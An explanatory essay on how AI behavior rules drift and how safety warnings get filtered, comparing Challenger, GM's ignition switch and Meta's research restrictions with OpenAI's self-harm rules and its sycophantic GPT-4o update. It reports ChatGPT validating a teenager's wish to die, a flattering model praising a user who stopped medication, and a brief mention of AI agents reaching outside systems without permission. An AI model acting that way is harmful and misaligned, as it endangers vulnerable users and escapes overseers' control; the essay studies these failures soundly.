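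People benefited less from the detail. In the test on nonviolent crime, three human annotators with the full definition failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. For harassment, the figures were much closer, at 43 and 38. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't hold such a detailed document in working memory, so annotators fall back on intuition. They cite psychological research for this but did not test it. They also examined 91 cases in which most annotators disagreed with most models. In these, annotators had often filed a conversation under a neighboring category or reacted to alarming words. Better training might prevent some of those errors.

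If people who apply such a document to hundreds of conversations lose track of its rulings, an approver who reads it once before a deadline will probably not do better. The detail that makes the rules consistent also makes them hard to check. Examples make graders apply a rule more consistently, even when the rule is bad. Some of the library's graders would reject the unannotated list of fasting guides under a vague rulebook, but all of them would accept it if they had the example on page 140.

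## How a harmful rule comes to look normal

A rule can become harmful through a series of small edits, each of which looks reasonable compared with the last. An approver who compares only the old wording with the new may never notice how much the rule has changed overall. The best-known study of this process is about the space shuttle.

### The damage that NASA learned to expect

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were supposed to seal the joint, but both failed in the cold that morning.

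In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the years before the launch. She found that people had gradually redefined departures from safety standards as acceptable, which she called the normalization of deviance.

The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. They ran tests and concluded that the erosion would stay within limits, and that the backup ring would hold if the erosion exceeded them. They judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again.

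Vaughan found a repeating sequence in which a sign of danger appeared, engineers officially acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle launched. When a later flight came back with damage, the engineers compared it with damage they had already accepted. They now considered some erosion normal, and only worse damage needed a new explanation. In 1985, gas burned through a primary ring and reached the backup. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before every flight that followed, including Challenger's.

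The engineers did this openly, taking their findings before each launch to a flight readiness review. The review started with the contractor, Morton Thiokol, and moved up through two NASA centers to headquarters. Reviewers at each level could challenge the analysis, but those near the top saw a much shorter version of it. Once a review had accepted the damage, that acceptance became part of the case for the next flight.

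Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected one of the arguments used in NASA's flight reviews. Gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not evidence of safety.

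### The amoral calculator

A simpler explanation is that NASA's managers knew the danger and launched anyway to protect their schedule. In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz called this kind of decision maker an "amoral calculator", who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

Vaughan began her research with a similar suspicion, because the waivers looked like violations. She then learned that waiving a requirement was an official NASA procedure and that the managers had followed it. In her account, the people who approved the launch conformed to their organization's rules and believed the risk was acceptable. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) write in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the process "does not require villains."

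The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A larger fine may deter a manager who knows he is trading safety for money, but it will do much less to deter a reviewer who thinks she is complying, because she sees no violation that could lead to a fine.

The two explanations are harder to separate in practice. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against it, and managers overruled them. According to Barkett and colleagues, repeated delays had reversed the burden of proof, so anyone urging caution had to show that a launch was unsafe. A manager in that position may consciously favor the schedule and still believe he is within safe limits, because earlier reviews have loosened those limits.

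### Whether people overlook gradual change

Vaughan's evidence is historical, but Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009) tested a related idea in four laboratory experiments. Participants approved or rejected another person's estimates of how much money was in a jar, and the estimator had a financial reason to exaggerate. In one condition the estimator inflated the estimates gradually over many rounds, and in the other the estimator gave honest estimates for a while and then suddenly inflated them. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates when the inflation had been gradual. Gino and Bazerman attributed at least part of the difference to participants failing to notice the gradual change.

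There is reason to be cautious about this evidence. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four papers. She denies it. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, but no independent team appears to have published a direct replication of it.

Related experiments have had mixed results. Garrett and colleagues (2016) found that people told bigger lies over repeated rounds when lying benefited them. In a study of bribery, however, Köbis and colleagues (2017) found that participants were more likely to commit a severe act when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had worked up to it through minor ones. Both studies examined people's own dishonesty rather than how they check someone else's work.

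In an experiment by Levari and colleagues (2018), participants judged whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical, a task that resembles internal review. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject proposals they would have approved earlier. Their standard shifted with the cases they had recently seen, and here it became stricter. If the effect also works in the opposite direction, reviewers who see more and more borderline requests will become more lenient.

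Introducing a harmful rule gradually also gives reviewers more chances to object. Suppose reviewers would object to a single large change 80% of the time, so it passes 20% of the time. If the drafters split it into four steps and reviewers object to each step 10% of the time, all four pass about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). But if reviewers object to each step 33% of the time, all four still pass about 20% of the time. Splitting the change makes it more likely to pass only when reviewers are much less likely to object to each step than to the whole change.

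### How an exception becomes a precedent

The library's example about the lonely boy could have arisen this way. Suppose the library's rulebook originally barred the chatbot from claiming to have feelings. A girl writes that her dog has died, and the chatbot's reply sounds heartless, so the drafters ask for an exception that lets it say "I'm sorry." The four departments agree, since people say this as a courtesy.

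No one complains about the exception, and a few months later the drafters cite it when they ask to have the chatbot tell children that it enjoyed talking about a book with them. Next they ask to add "I was hoping you'd come back." When they then propose that the chatbot tell a boy it will miss him terribly, the approvers see one more friendly sentence in a rulebook that already has many. They would see a direct contradiction if they compared it with the original rule.

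At each step, the absence of complaints seems to confirm the last decision, but how much it confirms depends on how often the library would hear of a harm. Suppose the chatbot has used one of these phrases in 2,000 conversations, that one in 200 left a child seriously more dependent on it, and that the library learns of one such case in 50. About ten children have been harmed, but the library should expect only 0.2 reports, and there is about an 82% chance it has received none. If the approvers first thought the phrase was as likely to be harmful as harmless, the lack of reports should raise their confidence that it is harmless from 50% to only 55%.

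An uneventful record is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. The Challenger disaster happened on the space shuttle's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Barkett and colleagues call it a logically invalid inference to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, which is slightly too strong.

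A rule on one subject can also serve as precedent for a rule on another, as Facebook's rule on migrants may have done for Meta's later chatbot rule on race.

### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

Testing this account against a real rulebook requires several versions of the same rule. OpenAI's rules on suicide and self-harm are the best public candidate because three dated versions exist and a lawsuit has drawn attention to the differences. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In October they amended their complaint to allege that the company had twice weakened its rules before he died.

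The earliest text is a set of behavior guidelines for ChatGPT, dated July 2022 according to Fortune (2023). The relevant passage, reproduced in the family's *First Amended Complaint*, listed kinds of inappropriate content that a user might request, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." It directed the people preparing training conversations to have the assistant refuse such requests, for instance with "I can't answer that."

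OpenAI published the second text, the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), on May 8, 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o. The third is the February 12, 2025 revision, *Model Spec* (2025).

| | July 2022 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | Must not encourage or enable self-harm |
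| Staying in the conversation | Not covered in the passage | Should not change or quit the conversation | Should never change or quit the conversation |
| Pointing to help | Not covered in the passage | Encourage users to seek support, and give crisis resources when applicable | When appropriate, gently encourage users to consider support and/or give crisis resources; always advise immediate help if the user is in imminent danger |

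The 2022 guidelines are worded more narrowly than the ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm" that the family takes them to be. A boy who writes that he feels hopeless has not requested content that promotes self-harm. But the sample refusal was curt, and the word "depicts" in the rule could cover a lot. The people preparing the training conversations may have applied the rule as broadly as the family believes, but only those conversations would show whether they did.

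The 2024 draft placed the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm among the rules that users and developers could not override, and the advice to stay in the conversation among the defaults that they could. The 2025 version also ranked the ban above the advice. However, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary issued on the family's side, describes staying in the conversation as the primary directive from 2024 on and the ban as secondary.

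According to the same summary, the February 2025 revision downgraded the ban to a duty to take care and to try to prevent imminent harm, but those phrases come from a section heading and a neighboring rule. The ban had its own heading in that section and kept the highest level of authority, and the complaint acknowledges that the sentence survived. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that OpenAI's February change was to introduce a list of disallowed content that left out self-harm.

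Some of the wording did become softer. The rule that the model "should not" change or quit the conversation now said it "should never" do so. Under the original advice on mental health, the model was to encourage users to seek support. Under the revision, it was to encourage them gently, when appropriate, to consider it. In the sample answer to someone who asks about suicide methods, the model still refuses and points to help, but the new answer ends by inviting the user to keep talking. The revision was stricter in other places. It required the model to advise immediate help whenever a user was in imminent danger, and it warned against unrealistic reassurance and normalizing harmful behavior.

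Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told Ostrovsky that the rules were contradictory because they required the model to keep a conversation going without enabling self-harm. A model can do both in a single exchange by refusing to give harmful information, responding with sympathy and directing the person to help, as in OpenAI's examples. The two instructions are harder to reconcile in a months-long conversation, because constant sympathetic attention may itself do harm if it replaces contact with other people. The examples on self-harm and mental health each consist of one message and an answer, so an approver who read all of them would not have seen this case.

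### What the rules can and cannot explain

A change in the text does not show that it changed the model's behavior. OpenAI said in the May 2024 draft that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, though parts of the document came from material it had used in training. The new wording therefore can't simply explain how GPT-4o behaved when it launched five days later.

The family points to Adam's chats after the February revision. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language, to about 300 a day in April, 17% of which did. A change in ChatGPT could have caused this increase, but so could a crisis that was worsening for other reasons, and we can't tell which from one person's figures.

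ChatGPT also gave answers that broke the written ban. The complaint quotes several in which it validated Adam's wish to die, so part of the problem may be that the model did not follow its rules. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% in OpenAI's tests on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

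In *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*, Harrison Dupré reported asking OpenAI why it had changed the guidance and whether it had consulted mental health experts. OpenAI responded with sympathy for the family and a list of current safeguards, including crisis hotlines, parental controls and the routing of sensitive conversations to safer models, but answered neither question. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

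There appears to be no public verdict on these claims as of early December 2026. Litigation against the company has grown in the meantime. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all filed in one week of October 2026.

### Why a refusal can also do harm

The family wants OpenAI to restore what the complaint calls a bright-line rule against engaging with users about self-harm. Whether the 2024 change weakened protections depends partly on whether such a rule protected people.

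A rule that makes the AI reply "I can't answer that" could harm someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, perhaps for the first time. They may take the reply as a rejection and not try again elsewhere. Research does not support the fear that talking about suicide puts the idea into a person's head. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies, none of which found that asking people about suicidal thoughts significantly increased those thoughts. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes an approach consistent with this. If a user writes about wanting to hurt themselves, ChatGPT should decline to help them do it, acknowledge their feelings and steer them toward help.

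The studies that Dazzi and colleagues reviewed did not test a chatbot that anyone can talk to for hours every night. They support a warm first response better than they support an instruction never to end the conversation. ChatGPT could also respond without flatly refusing to talk or offering to keep listening. According to the complaint, a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025 that it respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it is not human, that it cannot give the support the person needs, and that they should contact someone they trust or a crisis line.

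An approver in 2024 could therefore have had a good reason to replace the old rule and still have failed to ask how long the new kind of conversation should last. If the old rule was a crude first attempt that turned people away, removing it did not depart from a sound safety standard, and "normalization of deviance" is the wrong term. NASA's engineers, by contrast, started with a clear standard that the O-rings should not erode.

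### Whether this was drift

The family's lawyers told Ostrovsky that the amended complaint changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Edelson called OpenAI's changes an "intentional decision" to put engagement first. This is the amoral calculator explanation rather than drift. If OpenAI's staff had instead come to see each change as normal, it would be harder to prove that they knowingly disregarded a risk.

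If the family is right that the 2024 change was a complete reversal, it was the kind of abrupt change that reviewers should notice most easily. The February 2025 revision looks more like drift. Someone who compared it only with the previous version would have seen "should not" become "should never" and the passage about mental health become longer and kinder.

OpenAI offers a third explanation. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document has evolved substantially as OpenAI has learned more, including about what users prefer. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it said the update reinforced its commitments to customizability and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. Neither statement gives a reason for the changes on self-harm.

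Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for drift are present across the AI industry. From the Challenger accident, the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they take four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like friction, and shifts the burden of proof to those who urge caution.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat each uneventful release as proof that the next one is safe.
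- Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for how division of labor and hierarchy keep information from those who decide, leaves managers without the facts.
- Independent oversight erodes as overseers come to trust or depend on the organizations they oversee.

Possible examples of the first mechanism are easy to find at OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. But the company would have rushed in the same way if it had knowingly traded safety evaluation for an earlier launch.

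Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. To estimate that, researchers would also need organizations that had all four mechanisms and no disaster. They concede that the evidence from AI companies is consistent with drift but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They add that an engineer can measure an eroded O-ring, whereas the failures of an AI system are more diffuse, and that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were.

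One proposed test looks at when and how a company changes its policies. Changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. Drift should also make the policies more permissive over time. The publication of the 2024 draft just before a major launch would count as evidence of drift, but companies often publish rules and products together whatever the reason for the new rules. The test also can't distinguish drift from a deliberate choice, because a company that knowingly gave up safety to gain users would change its rules at the same times.

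In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) are more cautious about normalization of deviance. They studied incidents in 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute reached outside computer systems without permission. At OpenAI, staff had seen warning signs in late May, and evaluations resumed after a partial fix. Lemieux and Abouzeid still treat normalization of deviance as a hypothesis, because "one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance" and no available decision history is long enough to test it.

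That objection applies fully to Meta's chatbot standards. Outsiders have only passages from one version, and the messages from early 2024 suggest a decision from above at least as much as slow drift. OpenAI's self-harm rules are a slightly better case. Three published texts show two changes, but not whether anyone at OpenAI saw a danger, weighed it and accepted it, which Vaughan could document for flight after flight.

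### The records that would settle it

Vaughan could reject the amoral calculator explanation because NASA had kept its analyses and review documents and the investigation made them public. A comparable history of a behavior rule would need records of several consecutive decisions about the same subject, with the reasons people gave at the time, and those records would differ depending on which of the three explanations was correct.

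| In the record | Drift | Deliberate trade-off | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proposal is compared with | The last approved version | Expected gains in use, revenue or speed | New evidence about users' safety |
| How staff describe the risk | As similar to what they accepted before | As a known cost | As smaller, or better understood, than before |
| How staff treat a lack of reported harm | As proof that the last change was safe | As a reason to expect no consequences | As a question to investigate |
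| How they answer objections | By citing precedent | By citing business reasons | By citing evidence, or by changing the proposal |
| Direction of changes | Mostly more permissive, in small steps | Toward the expected gain, in steps of any size | Stricter or looser, depending on the evidence |

For OpenAI, the most useful documents would date from the nine months between the two versions of the Spec. The complaint alleges that internal data from this period showed a sharp rise in conversations about self-harm and other mental health crises. It alleges this "on information and belief," a legal phrase for a claim that a party believes but has not yet proved. If the data exist and the people who approved "should never change or quit the conversation" had read them, drift is a much less likely explanation for the rule. The reasons they wrote down would then matter most. They might have argued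 that users in crisis need someone who keeps listening, or that shorter conversations would hurt the product.

If the data never reached the reviewers, their comments might only compare the rule with its May 2024 wording and note that nobody had reported a problem. That would look like drift, at least for this one decision. A researcher would still need the earlier approvals to learn whether it had become a habit, and a list of the models OpenAI had trained on each version to learn whether it affected anyone.

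## How warnings are lost or discounted before the decision

Even if OpenAI had the data on self-harm that the Raine family describes, the people who approved the February 2025 rules may never have seen that data. A warning often starts with someone far from the decision, such as a tester or a clerk who reads complaints, and several other people have to pass it on.

In a chapter for NASA (2006), Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee the work and could still intervene. Nobody has to intend this. The structure influences both whether people receive information and how they interpret it. NASA's top administrators relied on project teams for engineering analysis, so once a team had decided that a problem was routine, the administrators heard that it was routine.

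Vaughan applies the term to Challenger and to the loss of a second space shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged Columbia's heat-resistant tiles on the first shuttle flight in 1981. Because the designers had expected to replace some tiles, NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem, and engineers left no trail of memos warning about it. In 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried to get satellite images of the damage. Managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not followed the proper procedure, and asked them to prove the shuttle was unsafe. Columbia broke up when it reentered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

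### From a remark to a line in a summary

The library's chatbot has been telling a lonely boy that it will miss him. Suppose a children's librarian notices that he has stopped coming to the reading club, and he tells her that the chatbot gets sad when he is out. She fills in a feedback form, but it has no category for a child's welfare, so she ticks "tone."

The product team receives the form along with eleven complaints about exclamation marks. In its monthly summary, the team reports "some feedback that replies are too effusive." The lawyer advises the team to send the original forms to as few people as possible, because the forms contain remarks by children. The four approvers therefore get only the summary, next to a chart showing that 94% of young readers like the chatbot, and they conclude that a few adults find the chatbot gushing.

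The librarian's warning went through four steps in which people classified it, summarized it, chose who would receive it and weighed it against other evidence. If a warning has an independent 80% chance of getting through each step, it has only a 41% chance of getting through all four (0.8⁴). The summary also left out the boy, so reviewers who relied on it all missed him, and a fifth reviewer who read it would miss him too.

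The library can't solve this by sending every form to every approver. The commission that investigated Challenger found that the length of NASA's list of critical items made each one seem less serious. Someone has to filter the warnings, and which ones reach the approvers depends on what that person knows and is trying to achieve.

### The ignition switch at General Motors

The best documented example of a misclassified warning comes from General Motors. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily, so a bump could move the key from "run" to "accessory." The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags also stopped working, because GM had designed them not to go off in a parked car.

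In 2014, GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. According to Weinstein and Wild's *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study*, which excerpts his findings, engineers in 2004 classified the stalling as a matter of "customer convenience." The problem then received less attention, and engineers weighed the cost of a repair, which would have been irrelevant if they had classified the stalling as a safety defect. Several committees considered solutions between 2004 and 2006, but none reclassified the problem.

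| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves a switch far below GM's own specification. |
| February 2005 | GM tells dealers, but not customers, that drivers can switch off the ignition by accident. It suggests removing unneeded items from key chains. |
| March 2005 | Engineers present possible solutions to a committee. Neither of the two "best solutions" improves the switch. |
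| 2005 | GM's safety investigators open a case and close it within a month. |
| 2006 | The engineer who approved the switch authorizes a stronger one but keeps the old part number. |
| 2007 | People outside GM connect the switch to airbag failures. |
| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers warn that it may have to pay punitive damages. |
| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff takes two switches apart and finds the change. |
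| 2014 | GM recalls the cars. |

One of these committees resembled a multi-function review. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) explains that GM drew its members from different vehicle systems so that they could recognize when a problem in one system affected another. The Cobalt's airbags were such a case because they depended on the position of the key, but the engineers studying the car in 2004 and 2005 did not know this. Someone else at GM did, since the company had designed the airbags that way. As in the hidden-profile experiments, the people discussing the problem lacked a fact that others in the organization knew.

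The committees also made it hard to tell who was responsible. The switch went through "an astonishing number of committees," Valukas wrote (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014), but he could not identify an actual decision maker. Nobody took on the duty to fix the switch, though everyone working on it shared that duty. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports that employees described a "GM nod," in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. GM dismissed 15 employees after the investigation. By then it had linked at least 13 deaths to the switch, while Weinstein and Wild put the toll at up to 90.

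The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, questioned whether the engineers misclassified the fault because they did not understand the airbags. It pointed out that in May 2004 GM's top recall committees had approved a recall of two other models because of stalling alone. GM already had a precedent, then, for treating a stall as a safety defect. The Cobalt engineers may not have known about that decision, which would be another case of structural secrecy, or they may have known and thought their case was different.

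Valukas also had only about two and a half months, during which his firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, called the report substantial but not necessarily authoritative. Valukas's firm had also been GM's outside counsel. But the central finding is unfavorable to the company, and the surviving committee documents support it.

A company that sorts problems with its behavior rules by topic may send them to the wrong reviewers. If staff file a sentence such as "I'll miss you terribly" under personality, the people who work on personality will judge it, and they may treat its popularity with users as a legitimate consideration. Child safety reviewers would judge the same sentence by a stricter standard. Filing mistakes are hard to correct later because the people who would recognize them may never receive the file.

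### Slides for Instagram's executives

Staff can also classify a warning correctly but limit who sees it. This is supported by the two episodes below from Meta, which involved a presentation on Instagram and research on virtual reality headsets. Neither episode concerned Meta's chatbot rules.

On August 25, 2026, lawyers for the states suing Meta in a federal court in Oakland, California, showed a jury an internal chat from July 2023. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reported its contents. At least six company lawyers edited slides that Instagram's well-being team was preparing for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. The lawyers removed data, including a finding that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. A sentence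 that had said teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media said in the edited version that they "care deeply" about it.

One team member wrote that the team apparently needed to limit the executives' "exposure to this information." She included an in-house lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" for anyone at Eulenstein's level or above, so that they created no litigation risk for Eulenstein or Mosseri. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote that the changes could affect the outcome of the discussion and asked whether the legal department wanted the team to share the slides at all.

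In his testimony, Fogu played down the changes. He said that "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing, and that when the lawyers removed something from the beginning of the presentation, the team made sure to include it later. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that he acknowledged that the 1.5 figure had been removed from one slide, but told Meta's lawyer that it appeared on another. Fogu also said that the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections that Instagram introduced in 2024.

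Mosseri testified that he had not known about the chat and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. He described legal review as a way to let all the experts comment on complicated questions. But he said that after a former employee leaked internal research in 2021, Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and reduced access to it across the company.

If Fogu is right, the warning reached the executives in a weaker form, and they acted on it anyway. Moving a figure to a later slide matters less than deleting it, although an executive who reads only the first slides would miss it either way. The chat is stronger evidence of what the lawyers intended than of what Mosseri learned.

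The trial did not settle the question. The next day, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.7 billion to end the case without admitting wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $16.7 Billion in Social Media Case* (2026). The agreement still needed a judge's approval.

### Questions that researchers could not ask

Two former Meta researchers described tighter restrictions on research to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, who worked at the company from 2018 to 2024, alleged in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that researchers studying sensitive topics needed a legal partner's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. He also said that Meta isolated risky research from the rest of the company, softened findings and had some evidence destroyed.

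In one example from his virtual reality research, Sattizahn said that after a study found emotional and psychological harm among users, particularly women, Meta removed questions about such harm from later research because it considered the answers too risky to know. He also alleged that when his team learned that underage users in Germany were receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs, Meta told him to erase the evidence.

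Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, alleged in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that a legal counterpart told her which research she could do, and that she was told not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced. As a result, she could not tell senators what share of children had been harmed.

Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It told Fox News that it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division, on issues including youth safety and well-being.

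Meta's figure of 180 approved studies contradicts the charge that it stopped all such research, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that lawyers removed particular questions, which could include the most important ones. To test that claim, an investigator would have to compare the proposed questionnaires with the approved ones. Until someone does so publicly, these remain allegations by two former employees, which the company denies.

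If the allegations are true, the effect on a later review would be worse than that of a weakened slide. An approver who reads a weakened slide may at least ask for the figures behind it. If researchers never asked children about harm, there are no figures to request, and an approver could easily mistake the lack of data for a lack of harm.

### Why lawyers narrow circulation

Companies can have lawful reasons to restrict warnings. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents, and a slide warning an executive about a danger may help prove that the company knew about it. Research can also contain private information, and a careless phrase in a draft may suggest more certainty than the data support. Lawyers commonly advise staff on wording, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites an article for in-house lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating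 the Internal Document from Hell."

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential legal advice out of a lawsuit. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the privilege is meant to encourage clients to speak frankly, so that their lawyers can talk them out of breaking the law. A company can lose the privilege by sharing the advice too widely, which gives lawyers another reason to keep the list of recipients short.

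Judges have disagreed about the limits of the privilege in Meta's case. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. court examined four documents in which researchers discussed lawyers' advice. One of them appears to be the July 2023 chat. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, which would remove the protection, but she did not decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026, a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about certain Meta research documents, as Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The judge at the Oakland trial, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, released the full chat because the redacted parts were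 business advice, which the privilege does not cover.

Limiting who sees a warning may be bad for the company even if it is legal. Suppose a harm would cost the company $100 million and has a 10% chance of occurring if the responsible executive hears nothing, so the expected cost is $10 million. A slide about the danger would add $20 million to the damages if the harm occurred anyway, because it would prove that the executive knew. Showing her the slide still lowers the expected cost if it leads her to reduce the chance of harm to below 8.3%, since 8.3% of $120 million is about $10 million. A lawyer whose only task is to reduce exposure in court will consider the extra $20 million but not the harm that the executive might prevent. The expected cost also leaves out any suffering for which the company never pays.

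Employees may hold back more than lawyers ask them to. Some at GM told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. In a review by several departments, the legal department may be one of the approvers and also decide what the others can read. Its edits would then affect their decisions as well as its own.

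### A vague doubt against favorable numbers

Decision makers can receive a warning and still give more weight to other evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when one user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

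This failed review covered a model update rather than a behavior rule. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the update broke a written rule. But the people approving the update had to weigh a warning against other evidence, as people approving a rule do.

OpenAI used four main kinds of checks before releasing an update like this one:

| Check | What it covered | Role in the launch | Result for this update |
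|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of math, coding, chat performance and personality | Estimated usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Conversations with staff who knew the Model Spec well | Informal judgment | Some testers thought the behavior felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Could block the launch | No failure mentioned |
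| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage when a small number of users tried the new version | Measured users' reactions | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

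The expert testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy either. OpenAI staff had discussed that risk for some time, but the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Like the engineers at GM, they noticed a real symptom but classified it as something that sounded minor.

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The release started on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

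The users' approval was weak evidence about sycophancy because people often like flattery. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also relied partly on users' ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on them.

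An example with invented numbers shows how an approver could have weighed the evidence. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. Users like 95% of the sycophantic updates and 80% of the others, while expert testers feel uneasy about 40% of the sycophantic ones and 10% of the others. If we treat the two groups' reactions as independent, the testers' unease raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 31%. The users' approval then raises it to 35%, because users like sycophantic updates more often than others, so good ratings here are no reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

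The value of testers' warnings depends on how often they also object to good updates. If they feel uneasy about good and bad updates equally often, say 40% of the time, their unease carries no information, and a company that always acted on it would delay many good updates. OpenAI did not publish how often its testers had raised such doubts before, or how often they had been right. Without those figures, we can't tell how unreasonable its decision was at the time.

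### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and would improve its other tests. It would sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

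These promises address the right failure. The testers' doubts reached the people making the decision, so OpenAI needed a rule about what to do with doubts more than a better way to collect them.

The public evidence on whether OpenAI kept the promises is incomplete. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its corrections, without technical details, and had not arranged for independent verification. It also listed questions that OpenAI's account left open, including who had authorized the April release, since OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model."

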